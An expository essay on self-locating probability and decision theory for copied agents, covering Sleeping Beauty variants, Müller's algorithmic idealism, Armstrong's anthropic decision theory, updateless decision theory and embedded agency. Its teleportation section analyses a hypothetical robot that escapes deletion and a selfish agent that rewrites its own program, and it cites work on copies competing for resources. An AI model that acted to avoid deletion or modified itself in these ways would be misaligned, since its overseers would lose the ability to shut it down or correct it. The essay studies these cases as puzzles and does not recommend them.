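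Each assumption has a consequence that its opponents find hard to believe. When a robot that uses self-sampling learns that it is in body A, its probability for heads rises from 1/2 to 2/3, because it had given 1/2 to the combination of heads and body A and only 1/4 to tails and body A. The engineers could instead start body A on Monday, toss the coin that evening, and start body B on Tuesday if it lands tails. On Monday, a robot that knows what day it is would then give a probability of 2/3 to heads, even though the coin is fair and nobody has tossed it yet. David Lewis, who told the story of the two gods, accepted this kind of result in Sleeping Beauty, a related puzzle in which experimenters wake a woman once or twice and erase her memory in between. Elga disagreed. With self-indication, the robot's probability for heads returns to 1/2 when it learns that it is in body A.

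Self-indication can make an agent nearly certain of something when its only evidence is that it exists. If tails produced a thousand bodies, the waking robot would give tails a probability of 1000/1001. Bostrom imagines physicists choosing between two theories of the universe, one of which implies a trillion times as many observers as the other. A philosopher who accepts self-indication could tell them that the experiment is unnecessary because the theory with more observers is almost certainly true.

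### A hundred laboratories

*On the significance of Wigner's Friend in contexts beyond quantum foundations* (Jones and Müller, 2024) shows how someone could get from Elga's principle to 2/3. Engineers first make a large number of copies of Freya and put each in her own laboratory. They then toss a fair coin in each laboratory and, if it lands tails, duplicate the Freya inside. (In the paper heads produces the extra copy, but the coin is reversed here to match the robots.) With a million laboratories, about half a million Freyas will wake alone and about a million will wake as one of a pair. All of them live in the same world, so Elga's principle applies, and each should give a probability of about 2/3 to tails in her laboratory.

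Suppose that, before the toss, the engineers tell each Freya her laboratory's number. Jones and Müller assume that this can't change her predictions, since all the copies go through the same procedure. But a Freya who knows she is in laboratory 7, like the robot, faces a single toss that will produce one or two copies of her. If the other laboratories no longer matter to her, 2/3 is the right answer for a single run too. In general, if result $i$ has probability $p_i$ and leads to $m_i$ copies, her probability for it is proportional to $m_ip_i$.

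This is a problem for defenders of 1/2. Self-sampling gives tails a probability of 50% if there is only one laboratory, about 58% if there are two, and 66.5% if there are a hundred. If Freya knows that she is in laboratory 7 of a hundred, a defender of 1/2 has to choose between two options, neither of them contradictory. She can keep counting the people in the other 99 laboratories, but then her belief about her own coin depends on how many strangers wake elsewhere. Or she can stop counting them because she knows she is not one of them, but then learning a meaningless laboratory number lowers her probability for tails from 66.5% to 50%.

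Jones and Müller also put Wigner in each laboratory, but the engineers duplicate only Freya when the coin lands tails. Wigner has heard the same explanation as Freya and wakes next to her, unable to tell whether there is a second Freya. He gives tails a probability of 1/2 while she gives it 2/3, because the procedure produces more Freyas than Wigners after tails. Neither can correct the other by pointing to a fact about the procedure.

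Self-indication supports the conclusion of the woman who watched an ordinary coin and became convinced that something was duplicating her at every toss. After $t$ tosses the duplicating world contains $2^t$ people, which offsets the fact that only one of them has her record, so the odds in favour of that world double with each toss. Self-sampling leaves the odds unchanged, since her record has a probability of $2^{-t}$ in both worlds. For the man with ten blue mornings, self-sampling still favours the duplicator over the deadly coin by 1,024 to 1, provided that he counts only the men alive that morning, because there is one such man after the duplicator but usually none after the coin. Self-sampling therefore distinguishes these two cases as Hutter's method does, although the result depends on whom he counts.

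### Captain Kirk before he beams down

In the cases so far, the agent has already woken and may already have a copy. Parfit's traveller asks his question before he presses the button. A case from the philosopher David Albert separates these two moments, and *Probability of self-location in the framework of the many-worlds interpretation*, by the physicist Vaidman (2025), quotes it at length. Captain Kirk is about to beam down to a planet and knows that the transporter is faulty. It will make two Kirks on the surface, one in a blue outfit and one in a green one. Both will arrive with their eyes closed. Each can then truly say that there is a definite fact about which Kirk he is, and can wonder about it until he looks at his outfit.

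Kirk is not ignorant in this way on the ship, because there is only one of him, he knows where he is, and he knows what will happen to everyone who arrives.

Albert doubts that science should use such probabilities even for the Kirks on the planet. At most, he argues, a theory about them could be well confirmed "for me", and physics would have to give up much of its ambition to describe the world objectively. Vaidman accepts that these probabilities are subjective in this sense but thinks they have a clear meaning on the planet. The two Kirks stand in different places, so an experimenter could tell them apart by physical means before they open their eyes. Each Kirk lacks a fact that exists, and Vaidman gives each colour a probability of 1/2. (He explains the number with a bet in which Kirk secretly chooses the colour himself, so that nobody who can see his outfit can exploit him.)

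Vaidman firmly holds that Kirk has nothing to be uncertain about while he is on the ship. Kirk knows that he will become two Kirks, and "Which of them will I be?" would have an answer only if something about him already picked out one of them.

Some philosophers argue that there were two Kirks on the ship all along, and that each could wonder which one he was. They rely on a view that goes back to Lewis, in which a person is an entire life stretched out in time and two lives can share a section, as two roads can run together for a few miles before they divide. Vaidman replies that the roads have different names on the shared stretch, whereas nothing on the ship distinguishes one Kirk from the other. He compares Kirk to a photon that reaches a half-silvered mirror and goes both ways. The comparison also applies to Orseau's robots, since nothing in the environment's list of events marks a robot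 beforehand as the future occupant of slot 2 rather than slot 3.

Kirk may still prefer one arrangement to another before he leaves. Vaidman allows that a person may care more about some of his successors than others, even though he knows they will all exist. This matches the reading on which the copy-centred AIμ's weights measure how much the agent cares about each copy.

One argument for Kirk giving blue a probability of 1/2 while he is still on the ship depends on his arriving with his eyes closed. He knows that he will then give blue 1/2, so perhaps he should do so now. If both Kirks instead arrive looking at their sleeves, each knows his colour at once, and neither is ever ignorant of it. In the quantum case, Vaidman finds it implausible that a blindfold could affect experimenters' results, so he is willing to extend the probabilities to observers who never wore one. He presents this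 as a reasonable postulate, not as a consequence of the physics.

Jones and Müller argue that classical physics does not determine this probability either. Before Freya's copies wake in the blue and green rooms, she could give any probability from 0 to 1 to seeing green without contradicting classical mechanics. Its predictions concern what outside observers can check, and no such observer could measure what "Freya" sees when there are two of her.

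Vaidman also shows that identical experiences are not enough to justify equal probabilities. Suppose the transporter sends Kirk left or right depending on a quantum measurement that, according to standard theory, gives "left" 90% of the time. On the many-worlds interpretation, there will be two Kirks with identical thoughts, one in each place. If each gave himself a 50% chance of being on the left, and observers in general reasoned this way, their predictions would disagree with a century of experiments. The philosopher Hilary Putnam took this to count against the many-worlds interpretation, but Vaidman blames the use of indifference. Indifference requires that there be no reason to prefer one place to the other, and the two Kirks differ in *amplitude*, the quantity from which quantum theory calculates probabilities.

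An ordinary copying machine produces no difference in amplitude, but the two rooms may differ in another way that some theorists consider a reason to assign them unequal probabilities.

### The length of an address

Hutter compares theories by the total length of two programs, one that computes the world and one that finds the observer's experience in it, a step he calls *observer localisation*. Leuenberger counts all such programs instead of only the shortest, giving each a weight of 2 to the minus its length and adding up the weights.

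Suppose the robot on Earth and its double on Mars are in rooms that look alike. The program that computes the world is the same for both, so its length doesn't affect the odds. If the shortest program that extracts the Earth robot's experience has 60 bits and the one for the Mars robot has 63, then, counting only these two programs, each robot calculates odds of 8 to 1 that it is on Earth. Observations they share don't change these odds. If a door opens on a red landscape, the Earth program no longer matches what the robot sees, so the robot can conclude that it is on Mars.

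The method therefore rejects indifference whenever one address is shorter. Its defenders can say that it only applies the preference for simplicity that every learner like AIXI needs. Here, though, that preference doesn't help an agent predict correctly, as it does elsewhere. If engineers make 1,000 such pairs, all 2,000 robots will be about 89% confident that they are on Earth, and the 1,000 on Mars will be wrong. The choice of universal computer also matters, because a different one could give Mars the shorter address.

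In the coin case, the method can give either of the standard answers, depending on how the program finds the robot. The program might list the robots that are awake and pick one by number, which takes one more bit if two robots are awake than if only one is. Each of the two bodies in the tails world then has half the weight of the single body in the heads world, so the two worlds have equal weight and tails gets 1/2. Alternatively, the program might give the coordinates of a point in the building. Coordinates take the same number of bits whether or not there is another robot, so all three bodies have equal weight and tails gets 2/3. If one kind of program is much shorter than the other, it dominates the sum.

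Leuenberger uses address lengths to question Bostrom's argument that if simulated people greatly outnumber biological ones, we are probably simulated. To get the odds of being simulated, Leuenberger multiplies the ratio of simulated to biological people by the ratio of the average weights that their extracting programs receive. Suppose there are 1,000 simulated people for every biological one, but finding a simulated mind inside a computer takes 12 more bits. Each extra bit halves the odds, so they fall to 1,000 to 4,096, a probability of about 20%. Nobody knows the real difference in bits, but Leuenberger argues that it could easily be more than a few.

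### Leuenberger's weights for other minds

Hutter gives the signals in an observer's sensory nerves as an example of the experience a theory must extract. Leuenberger objects that an injury to the visual cortex changes what a person experiences even if the signals from the eyes stay the same. Leuenberger therefore uses the state of the whole brain or computer to weight mind-states. For an agent in mind-state $a$, the weight of mind-state $b$ is of order $2^{-K(b\mid a)}$.

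Two identical copies have the same mind-state $b$, even if one is on Earth and the other is on Mars. Because $b$ is one string of bits, the formula gives it a single weight, so a robot cannot use the formula to calculate the probability that it is on Earth rather than Mars.

Copies can get different weights once their mind-states differ. Suppose one copy of a robot sees a corridor it has seen every day for years, and the other sees a red desert for the first time. The robot's old memory already contains most of the information needed to compute the view of the corridor. If the program for the corridor copy's mind-state is five bits shorter than the program for the desert copy's, the robot about to be copied should give the corridor copy 32 times as much weight, ignoring the unknown constant factors in the formula. Similarly, if Mars is full of surprises, a traveller's mind-state after teleporting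 there gets less weight than his mind-state after a day at home, even if the machine copies him perfectly.

It would be odd to care 32 times less about a successor because it has a more interesting view. Leuenberger could accept this consequence, since he doesn't claim that his theory matches ordinary feelings. But neither robot can use the weights to predict what it will see when the door opens, because they are not probabilities of what comes next. They need not add up to one, and the random program that generates the mind-states need not generate them in chronological order, so an agent's mind-state from yesterday can also have a large weight. (This doesn't affect the agent's choices, because it cannot influence yesterday.)

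### Müller's theory of the next observation

Müller intends his algorithmic idealism to give that prediction. He imagines a dying patient who has paid to be scanned and simulated, and asks her doctor whether she will really wake up in the computer. The doctor replies that there is a human being now and will be a simulation later, and that there is nothing else to know. Vaidman treats the case of Kirk on the ship similarly. Müller thinks the patient needs a better answer.

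Müller's theory begins with the agent's complete state at one moment, including memories it is not aware of. *Realism about the external world* (2026), a written debate between Müller and the philosopher Kelvin McQueen, restates the central postulate. An agent in state $x$ will next be in some other state $y$, and for the agent, $y$ is the result of a random experiment. The probability of $y$ depends only on $x$, and it equals the probability that an ideal method of induction would assign to $y$ given a complete description of $x$.

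*Law without law* (Müller, 2017) treats this probability as a law of nature, not as anyone's opinion. In Müller's example, an insect crawling over the edge of a table has a high chance of being in a falling state next, even if it is too simple to believe anything. In the version he has worked out mathematically, a state is a string of bits, and the next state adds a 0 or a 1 with the probability that Solomonoff's theory of induction assigns to it.

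On this theory, the robot with a double on Mars is the state $x$, which both bodies realise, so there is no unknown fact about whether it is on Earth or Mars. Müller calls it a category mistake to ask which of the two bodies the agent is. He therefore gives no probability for being a particular copy and instead asks what the agent will see next.

Suppose $x$ contains years of memories of the corridor, and ideal induction assigns 97% probability to seeing it again when the door opens and 3% to seeing a desert. The agent should then expect the corridor with 97% confidence. This holds whether there is one double on Mars or a million, because the formula does not include the number of copies.

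Müller counts this as an advantage in cosmology. Some models of the universe imply that random fluctuations produce vast numbers of *Boltzmann brains*, clumps of matter that briefly match a human brain, including false memories. If they outnumber ordinary brains in the same state by $10^{100}$ to 1, indifference implies that a person with ordinary memories is almost certainly a Boltzmann brain and should expect her surroundings to become chaotic. On Müller's theory, she should expect her surroundings to stay ordinary, because her memories support that prediction.

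But an engineer watching both rooms knows that one robot will certainly see the corridor and the other will see the desert. The agent's 97% for the corridor is close to what happens on Earth and far from what happens on Mars. Müller accepts this. He uses the term *probabilistic changeling* for a body whose future departs from the agent's probabilities in this way, and he insists that a changeling is as conscious as anyone else. The robot in the desert remembers everything up to the opening of the door and will sincerely report that the 3% event happened to it. If the engineers repeat the experiment 1,000 times, they will collect 1,000 reports from each room, whether the true figure is 97%, 50% or 1%.

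In *Law without law*, Müller hopes to test the theory indirectly, arguing that if it predicts ordinary experiments correctly, we should be more confident in what it implies about copies. He has proved that its predictions approach those of physics for an observer with a long enough record, if physics is computable. Everyday experience therefore does not refute the theory. But the proof gives little support to the 97%, because self-sampling and self-indication are equally compatible with ordinary physics when nobody is copied.

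The bit-string version may not even produce the 97%. Müller considers all universal computers and counts a result as a prediction only if it does not depend on which one is used. For a single door, one computer might give 97% to the corridor and another 60%, in which case the theory would make no prediction. It might still make one where the state supports one outcome so overwhelmingly that the results from all reasonable computers agree. This version also assumes that an agent never forgets, and Müller is still working on a replacement.

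Sienicki (2024), in *Algorithmic Idealism I*, separates what Müller has postulated from what he has proved, and treats the claims about Boltzmann brains and simulations as predictions that depend on the theory. Sienicki adds that duplicating an agent's information does not by itself settle whether the duplicate is numerically the same person. Müller's probabilities don't settle this either, because they concern which state follows which. A traveller who accepts them could learn that he should expect to see Mars and still wonder whether the person who sees it will be him.

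## Can an agent choose well without knowing which copy it is?

Parfit and the philosopher Stuart Armstrong both argue that an agent can decide what to do without first settling questions about its identity. Parfit's argument concerns what a traveller has reason to care about when he must decide whether to press the button but can't find out whether he will be the one who wakes on Mars. Armstrong's concerns how copies should bet. It bears on a robot that wakes in one of two identical rooms and may have to act before anyone has settled what probability it should give to being the copy.

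### What Parfit thinks matters

Most people care more about their own future than a stranger's, and would say this is because the future person will be them. Parfit thinks that what matters is *Relation R*, not identity. Relation R consists of psychological connectedness (direct links such as remembering an experience or carrying out an earlier intention) and continuity (overlapping chains of such links). In their lecture notes *Never forget where you came from*, Moore and Gottlieb reconstruct his argument from two cases.

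In the Branch-Line Case, Parfit regards the dying man's replica as someone else. But the replica remembers the same childhood and will carry on the same projects, so the dying man has as much reason for special concern about the replica as about his own future self.

The other is the Combined Spectrum, a series of imaginary operations in which surgeons replace a growing share of a person's cells with cells modelled on somebody else's, so that body and mind change together. The patient survives the smallest operation, but the largest leaves a different person. For some operations in between, Parfit thinks "Will it be me?" is an empty question, because someone could know what happened to every cell and every memory and have nothing left to find out. Identity is all or nothing, so if it were what mattered, a few extra cells somewhere in the series would have to determine whether what matters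 is preserved. Relation R instead weakens gradually from one operation to the next.

In *What counts as death?*, Karnofsky describes holding a view of this kind. He thinks of himself as replaced by a new person at every moment, and cares about his successors much as he cares about friends, because they will continue his relationships and projects. If someone vaporised him and built a copy elsewhere, he would think of it as teleporting. He presents this as how things feel to him and doesn't claim to have proved it.

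A selfish traveller will find this irrelevant, because he wants to know whether *he* will see the red landscape or see nothing, not who will finish his projects. Parfit can answer that a man who knows what will happen to every cell and memory has nothing further to learn, but the traveller disputes exactly that. If there is a further fact, he can never learn it, whereas a traveller who cares about Relation R can at least check whether he will get what he wants by asking how well the machine preserves memories. This doesn't show that Parfit's view is true, but it does make the view easier to live by.

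Parfit argues that the traveller can't justify concern for their own future by pointing out that every animal has it, because evolution would have produced this attitude whether or not it was justified. Moore and Gottlieb suggest another defence, that identity might be a biological fact that holds up across everything that happens in real lives, and that a theory of rational concern perhaps needn't cover science fiction. This defence may be enough for people, but not for robots that engineers can copy.

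At the moment of copying, Relation R connects the old robot equally well to both new ones. An old robot that accepts Parfit's view still has to decide whether to add up their rewards or average them. Neither new robot can use Relation R to work out which room it is in, which could matter if someone offers it a bet.

### A ticket that pays on tails

Armstrong (2011), in *Anthropic decision theory for self-locating beliefs*, works out how copies should bet without assigning a probability to being any particular copy. His example can be adapted to the coin case, in which engineers start a robot in one body after heads and two after tails. The engineers offer every robot that wakes a ticket that costs $x$ and pays 10 if the coin landed tails.

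The robots run the same program and can't tell their rooms apart, so after tails they either both buy or both refuse. Before the toss, the original robot can therefore ask what it would want any robot that wakes to do. If it adds up the gains of all copies, buying is worth

$$\tfrac12(-x)+\tfrac12\cdot 2(10-x)=10-\tfrac32x$$

and it wants them to buy at any price below about 6.67. If it averages their gains, buying is worth

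$$\tfrac12(-x)+\tfrac12(10-x)=5-x$$

and it wants them to buy only below 5. At a price of 6, the robot that adds expects to gain 1 and the robot that averages expects to lose 1. Orseau's copy-centred agent averages, so it would refuse. The only probability in either formula is the coin's, which nobody disputes.

The robots that wake still have to carry out the plan. Armstrong assumes that an agent can commit itself to a later decision, as long as its later self remembers the commitment and has the same preferences. If the engineers built the robots from scratch after the toss, no earlier robot could have made a plan. For this case, Armstrong appeals to the principle that an agent's origins are irrelevant if the choices, consequences and probabilities are the same. A robot that had forgotten its life before the toss shouldn't pay to recover those memories just to decide about a ticket.

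Selfish robots are harder to deal with, because there is more than one way to be selfish. Suppose that after heads the engineers choose at random which of the two bodies to start. A robot that cares only about body A loses nothing if the coin lands heads and the engineers start body B, so buying is worth

$$\tfrac14(-x)+\tfrac14\cdot 0+\tfrac12(10-x)=5-\tfrac34x$$

and it buys below 6.67. Another robot might care about whichever body is running after heads, since its mind is the same in both, but only about its own body when two are running. Buying is then worth $5-x$, so it pays no more than 5. (For selfish agents, Armstrong needs the further principle that robots facing the same linked choices with the same payoffs should decide alike. He concedes that some decision theorists would reject it.)

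The price an averaging robot will pay also depends on whom it includes in the average. If it cares equally about $n$ other robots that take no part in the experiment, its highest price is

$$x=\frac{20(1+n)}{4+3n}$$

which is 5 when there are no others, 6.47 when there are ten and 6.64 when there are a hundred. Self-sampling had the same peculiarity in the case of Freya's laboratories, where it seemed arbitrary whom she should count as a fellow observer. Armstrong turns this into a question about whom the agent cares about, which at least is something a designer can decide.

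### Why the price doesn't reveal the belief

An observer can't infer the probability a robot gives to tails from its purchases alone, because the price it will pay also depends on how many tickets it counts as consequences of its choice. Under *causal decision theory*, an agent counts only what its action causes, which here is the purchase of one ticket. Under *evidential decision theory*, it counts everything its action is a sign of. If the coin landed tails and the robot buys, its copy is certain to be buying too, so it counts two tickets.

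| Probability the waking robot gives to tails | Gains it counts after tails | Highest price it will pay |
|---|---|---|
| 1/2 (self-sampling) | its own | 5 |
| 1/2 (self-sampling) | both copies', added | 6.67 |
| 2/3 (self-indication) | its own | 6.67 |
| 2/3 (self-indication) | both copies', added | 8 |

If a robot will pay 6 for a ticket but not 7, it may think tails is no more likely than heads and count two tickets, or it may think tails is twice as likely and count one. Armstrong notes that these two combinations of belief and decision theory generally lead to the same decisions, so an observer can't infer either one from the robot's choices without knowing the other.

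A robot that gives tails 2/3 and also counts both tickets is counting the second copy twice. If it buys at 7, then in 1,000 runs with 500 heads and 500 tails, the robots buy 1,500 tickets for 10,500 and win 10,000, a loss of 500. A robot that added up its copies' expected gains before the toss would have told them to refuse.

Asking the robots for their probabilities doesn't get round the problem if they have a reason to shade their answers. Suppose the engineers ask each robot for its probability $q$ that the coin landed tails, and fine it $q^2$ after heads and $(1-q)^2$ after tails. With a single forecaster, a fine of this kind makes honesty the best policy. Here, a robot that wants the lowest expected total of fines minimises

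$$\tfrac12q^2+\tfrac12\cdot 2(1-q)^2$$

and answers 2/3. If it wants the lowest expected average, the factor of 2 disappears and it answers 1/2. Both answers can come from robots that have no opinion about which copy they are.

Armstrong applies the same reasoning to Bostrom's philosopher, who infers from his own existence that the universe probably has more observers. Suppose the small universe contains one such philosopher and the large one contains a trillion trillion. If he cares only about himself, he should bet on the large universe only at even odds or better, because he will collect a single prize there. If he cares about everyone's total welfare, he should accept odds of a trillion trillion to one, even though he would seem absurdly sure of himself to an onlooker, because in the large universe all the other philosophers will make the same bet and win with him.

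If a robot that adds assigns probability 2/3 to tails and follows causal decision theory, it chooses the plan it would have made before the toss. *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?* (2024) examines when, more generally, a causal decision theorist could justify the policy that is best in advance by adopting suitable self-locating beliefs. One version in the paper lets the agent assign probabilities to its future actions as well as to its present situation. The beliefs must not depend on what the agent values, because otherwise one could choose the action first and then adjust the probabilities to fit.

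### A policy for every room

Armstrong describes his theory as the version for copies of a more general approach called *updateless decision theory*, which began with an idea of Wei Dai, a computer scientist and frequent contributor to LessWrong. Unlike AIXI, an updateless agent doesn't reweight its hypotheses after each percept. It keeps the weights it started with and uses them to choose a whole policy:

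$$\pi^*=\arg\max_{\pi}\sum_w P(w)\,U(w,\pi)$$

Here $P(w)$ is the initial probability of world $w$, and $U(w,\pi)$ is the value of the outcome there if every copy follows policy $\pi$. A percept only determines which of the policy's instructions applies. The agent doesn't need to work out which copy it is before choosing a policy, because the policy covers all of them. *Another attempt to explain UDT* puts this as "You're all your copies at once", which holds until you learn which one you are.

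The method also applies to robots that learn which copy they are. Suppose each room has a letter on its wall, and the engineers again always use body A after heads. A robot that adds up gains would want its copies to pay up to 5 in room A and up to 10 in room B, where the coin must have landed tails. A robot that averages gains would also want them to pay up to 10 in room B, but only up to 3.33 in room A, because after tails a gain in room A counts for half. A robot that used self-sampling and counted only its own ticket would also pay up to 3.33 in room A, because seeing the letter lowers its probability for tails to 1/3. So seeing the letter changes the price a robot would pay, but doesn't make it any easier to infer the robot's belief from that price.

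In these examples, an agent that updated on its percepts could have found the same prices by choosing suitable beliefs. Updateless theory departs further from ordinary decision-making in a problem known as counterfactual mugging. Engineers toss a fair coin. If it lands tails, they ask the robot for 1. If it lands heads, they give it 10, provided they have correctly predicted that it would have paid on tails. Before the toss, being the kind of robot that pays is worth

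$$\tfrac12\cdot 10-\tfrac12\cdot 1=4.5$$

Once the robot knows that the coin landed tails, though, paying gets it nothing. An updateless agent pays anyway. In *Where do selfish values come from?*, Dai says that AIXI would refuse. A simplified AIXI with only two hypotheses, one for each result, illustrates why. When it learns that the coin landed tails, the weight of the heads world drops to zero and takes with it the only reason to pay. (Commenters on the post doubted whether the full AIXI's choice is well defined, because it is unclear how anyone would explain the problem to it through percepts.)

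Many people think the robot should keep its money, since the payment benefits it only in a world that didn't happen. That reason doesn't apply when an agent sacrifices something for its copy, because the copy exists.

### The robot left behind

Copy-then-delete teleportation can create a conflict between a robot and its own earlier plan. For a single trip at $\gamma=0.9$, Orseau's copy-centred agent requires more than 11 times its usual reward. Suppose the engineers offer 15 instead of the usual 1. The robot in the new slot will receive 15 and then 1 at every later step, a discounted total of 24, while the robot left behind will get nothing. The average is 12, more than the 10 the robot can expect if it stays at home, so it accepts.

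Now suppose the door of the old room is unlocked. The robot left behind can walk out before the engineers delete it, miss one reward and then earn 1 per step, for a total of 9. If it does, the engineers cancel the payment, and the robot in the new slot also misses one reward and ends up with 9. Orseau's framework excludes this case. Before the copying, the robot would have preferred its future self to stay in the room, because an average of 12 is better than 9. But the robot that finds itself in the old room is choosing between 9 if it leaves and 0 if it stays.

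What it does depends on how its concern changes after the copying:

| After the copying, the robot | If left behind, it | Accepting is worth | So beforehand it |
|---|---|---|---|
| cares only about itself | walks out | 9 | refuses the offer |
| still cares equally about both copies | stays | 12 | accepts |
| cares only about itself but has bound itself to stay | stays | 12 | accepts |

A selfish robot that can foresee its escape should therefore refuse, because accepting would leave it with less than the 10 it gets at home. (If it added up its copies' rewards beforehand, it would still accept, since two robots with 9 each get 18 in total.) If it can lock the door from outside or rewrite its program before the trip, it should do that and then accept. A comment under Dai's post has the same conclusion, that an egoist who foresees such a conflict has a reason to turn itself into a different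 kind of agent before the copying.

Conflicts between an agent's desires at different times are called *dynamic inconsistency*. *Updateless Decision Theory*, an explanatory page on LessWrong, gives the example of people who keep snoozing their alarms. The comparison is only partly apt, because the sleeper who gets out of bed benefits from the early start, while the robot that sits and waits for deletion gets none of the 15.

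Armstrong's principle of commitment doesn't oblige that robot to stay, because he applies it only to later selves with the same preferences. Selfish copies have different preferences, even if they would express them in the same words. He compares them to two nationalists in different countries who both believe "my country right or wrong". A selfish robot therefore needs another way to hold its copy to the agreement, such as a lock.

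Locking the door ensures that the robot stays, but it doesn't show that the robot has a reason to. The best argument for staying is that the robot agreed to the deal when it had an equal stake in both outcomes, and that robots known to keep such agreements get offers worth 12 while others get offers worth 10. The robot in the old room can accept all of this and still object that the benefit went to another robot. Parfit's view might persuade it to stay, since it and the robot in the new slot are equally R-related to the robot that made the agreement. But if it doesn't care about Relation R, it has made no mistake about the facts or the arithmetic.

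Dai raises a version of this problem about people. Someone whose values have become selfish through experience could freeze them as they are now, or he could treat the change as a mistake and rewind them to an earlier state. For the robot left behind, rewinding to the moment before the copying would be enough to make it stay. But it isn't obvious why it should stop there, and Dai observes that someone who rewound his values to before his first observation would no longer be selfish at all. In a later post, *UDT shows that decision theory is more puzzling than ever*, he lists selfish values among the open problems. Updateless theory avoids the inconsistency, but only by assuming that the agent's values don't depend on which copy it turns out to be.

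*Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) studies when agents keep their properties over time and sketches some basic results for several versions of updateless theory. The selfish robot is an example of an agent that would not keep its properties, because it would rewrite itself before its first trip.

An agent can prepare for being copied only if it knows that the copying is coming. Brcic and Yampolskiy (2021), in *Impossibility Results in AI*, consider an agent that gets copied by accident, for instance when a network transfer fails to delete the original. They argue that neither copy can perfectly control the other if each cares only about the rewards that reach its own body and both need the same scarce resource. They only sketch a proof, and they allow that one copy might submit to the other in particular circumstances. Designers could avoid the conflict by making agents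 care about all their copies, but the agents would then have to recognise those copies, and an impostor might pass for one.

### One policy, two robots

If both robots run the same policy, perhaps they are a single agent and there is no conflict to resolve. Sienicki (2025), in *Algorithmic Idealism III*, proposes consistent decision-making as the criterion of identity. This criterion is a postulate within a speculative reformulation of quantum mechanics, so it gives the view little independent support.

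The idea works well while the robots' percepts are the same. Suppose that, before either robot can tell which room it is in, the engineers ask both to confirm the deal and will lock the doors if both robots confirm. Even a selfish robot should confirm. It knows that its double will give the same answer, and if it thinks it is equally likely to be either robot, confirming is worth 12 and refusing is worth 9. For this choice, it makes no difference whether we treat the robots as one agent or two.

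Once one robot sees a number on the wall that the other doesn't, the two still have the same policy, but that policy may lead them to act against each other. Two copies of AIXI have the same policy by definition, and each counts only the rewards in its own history. If the one left behind has learned what the unlocked door means, their shared policy will make it walk out at the other's expense. Counting robots with the same policy as one agent is also too broad, because it would include two robots from different factories that happened to run the same program, even if they had entirely separate histories.

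Armstrong's theory requires much less than a shared identity. He defines a *self-confirming linking* as an assumption about how two agents' decisions are related that comes true if both believe it. For identical robots, "We shall both choose the same" is a self-confirming linking, but "We shall choose differently" is not, because robots that both believed it would reason identically and make the same choice. An agent that follows his theory adopts such an assumption with any other agent that would also adopt it, then picks the best action under that assumption.

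This allows some cooperation between robots that are not quite alike. In one of Armstrong's examples, rescaled to the ticket that pays 10, each robot has an even chance of liking the ticket's colour, which would make the ticket worth an extra 0.5 to that robot. Both robots want to maximise total winnings, but neither cares whether the other enjoys the colour. They will both buy at a price of 6 and both refuse at 8, whether or not they like the colour, so they can safely assume they will choose alike. The assumption can fail at 6.80, because a robot that made it would expect to gain 0.3 by buying if it liked the colour and to lose 0.2 if it didn't, so one might buy and the other refuse. At prices in this range, Armstrong's agents drop the assumption and neither buys.

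Brcic and Yampolskiy doubt that this kind of reasoning will reconcile copies in practice. It requires simple games and exactly the same conditions for both copies, and they note that human minds are very similar, as minds go, yet people don't reliably cooperate because they think alike. Copies of a program are far more alike than people, at least at first. But the robot in the old room can't reason that both will choose the same, because it has to decide whether to walk out and lose its double the 15, while the robot in the new slot has no such decision to make.

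## Do theories of agents inside the world remove the limits?

AIXI is not part of any world it considers, and critics attribute several of its problems to this. For example, it may drop an anvil on its own processor, and it has no hypothesis that corresponds to "I am the computation in the box on the left". Theorists have since proposed agents that are part of the worlds they reason about. If AIXI's limits all came from being outside the world, these agents should not have them.

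Cut-and-paste teleportation, which erases the robot from its old body as it moves to the new one, is a useful test of these theories. If asked afterwards what had happened to it, AIXI could report only that its percepts had changed. An agent inside the world might also be able to say which machine it now runs on, and perhaps whether it is the robot that set out. The theorists did not have teleportation in mind, so we mostly have to infer their agents' answers from the definitions.

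### From colours to transistors

An agent inside the world has to connect its data to the physical things it believes exist. A robot's data might be a row of colours, while its theory of the world is about atoms. In *Building Phenomenological Bridges* (2013), which is based on Yudkowsky's ideas, Bensinger calls a claim that links the two a *bridge hypothesis*.

His example is Cai, an imaginary agent that receives the colours cyan, yellow and magenta in groups of four. Cai assumes that it is the centre tile of a three-by-three grid, and that each group of colours shows the tiles below it, to its left, above it and to its right. Tiles can be black, white or grey. Two hypotheses fit everything Cai has seen. In the first, black always looks cyan, white looks yellow and grey looks magenta, but the laws for how tiles change have several exceptions. In the second, the only law is that neighbouring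 grey and white tiles swap shades, but a grey tile above Cai looks cyan. The second hypothesis has simpler physics but a more complicated bridge. The two hypotheses predict different later observations, so Cai may be able to decide between them with more data.

Bensinger warns against making bridges too complicated or too simple. If any bridge were allowed, Cai could believe that the universe is a single apricot, with a separate link from each atom to some elaborate experience. If Cai insisted on the simplest bridge, it would conclude that the world consists of objects shaped like its own mental states.

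A bridge can also link an agent's data to its own hardware. People learned that they think with their brains by opening other people's heads and realising that they had the same organ. An AI could examine its transistors under a microscope and see that each has a positive or negative voltage. It would then only need to work out which voltage corresponds to a 1 in its data.

Designers could fix the bridge in advance, but Bensinger argues that they aren't certain how an agent's data arise from its hardware, and that the hardware may change. Teleportation is an extreme case of such a change. A robot with the fixed rule "my data are the contents of box 1" would be wrong about its hardware after one trip. A robot that can revise the rule might compare "my data come from box 1 until noon on Tuesday and from box 2 after that" with "my data come from whichever machine runs my program". These rules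 make different predictions about a trip to box 3, so after that trip the robot can conclude that its data follow its program. It can then report which box it used to run on and which it runs on now.

The bridge doesn't help determine whether the robot that arrives is the one that set out. The claims "my data follow my program" and "each trip ends one robot and starts another, whose data continue the first one's" both link the same data to the same boxes.

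Bensinger says a good theory must include bridge hypotheses, but leaves the algorithm as an open problem. Even Cai's picture of itself can't be complete, because a single black tile is far too simple to do Cai's computing.

### An agent that its world computes

Orseau and Ring, in *Space-Time Embedded Intelligence* (2012), put the whole agent into the world in two steps. They first move its code and memory into the environment, which can then alter both, while an unlimited machine outside the world still runs the code. They then remove the outside machine, so that the environment computes the agent along with everything else. The best agent is now

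$$\pi^*=\arg\max_{\pi_1\in\Pi^{l}}V(\pi_1),\qquad V(\pi_{<t})=\sum_{\pi_t}\rho(\pi_t\mid\pi_{<t})\,\big[\gamma_t\,u(\pi_{1:t})+V(\pi_{1:t})\big]$$

Here $\pi_t$ is the content at time $t$ of the part of the world that holds the agent. The environment $\rho$ assigns a probability to each new content given the earlier ones, $u$ is the utility of the history so far, and $\gamma_t$ is the weight of step $t$. The formula has no separate actions or percepts, since both are changes in that content. The only choice is the initial program $\pi_1$, which may have at most $l$ bits. After that, the environment's laws determine everything. Orseau and Ring conclude that only the programmers make a genuine choice, but point out that the programmers are also part of the environment.

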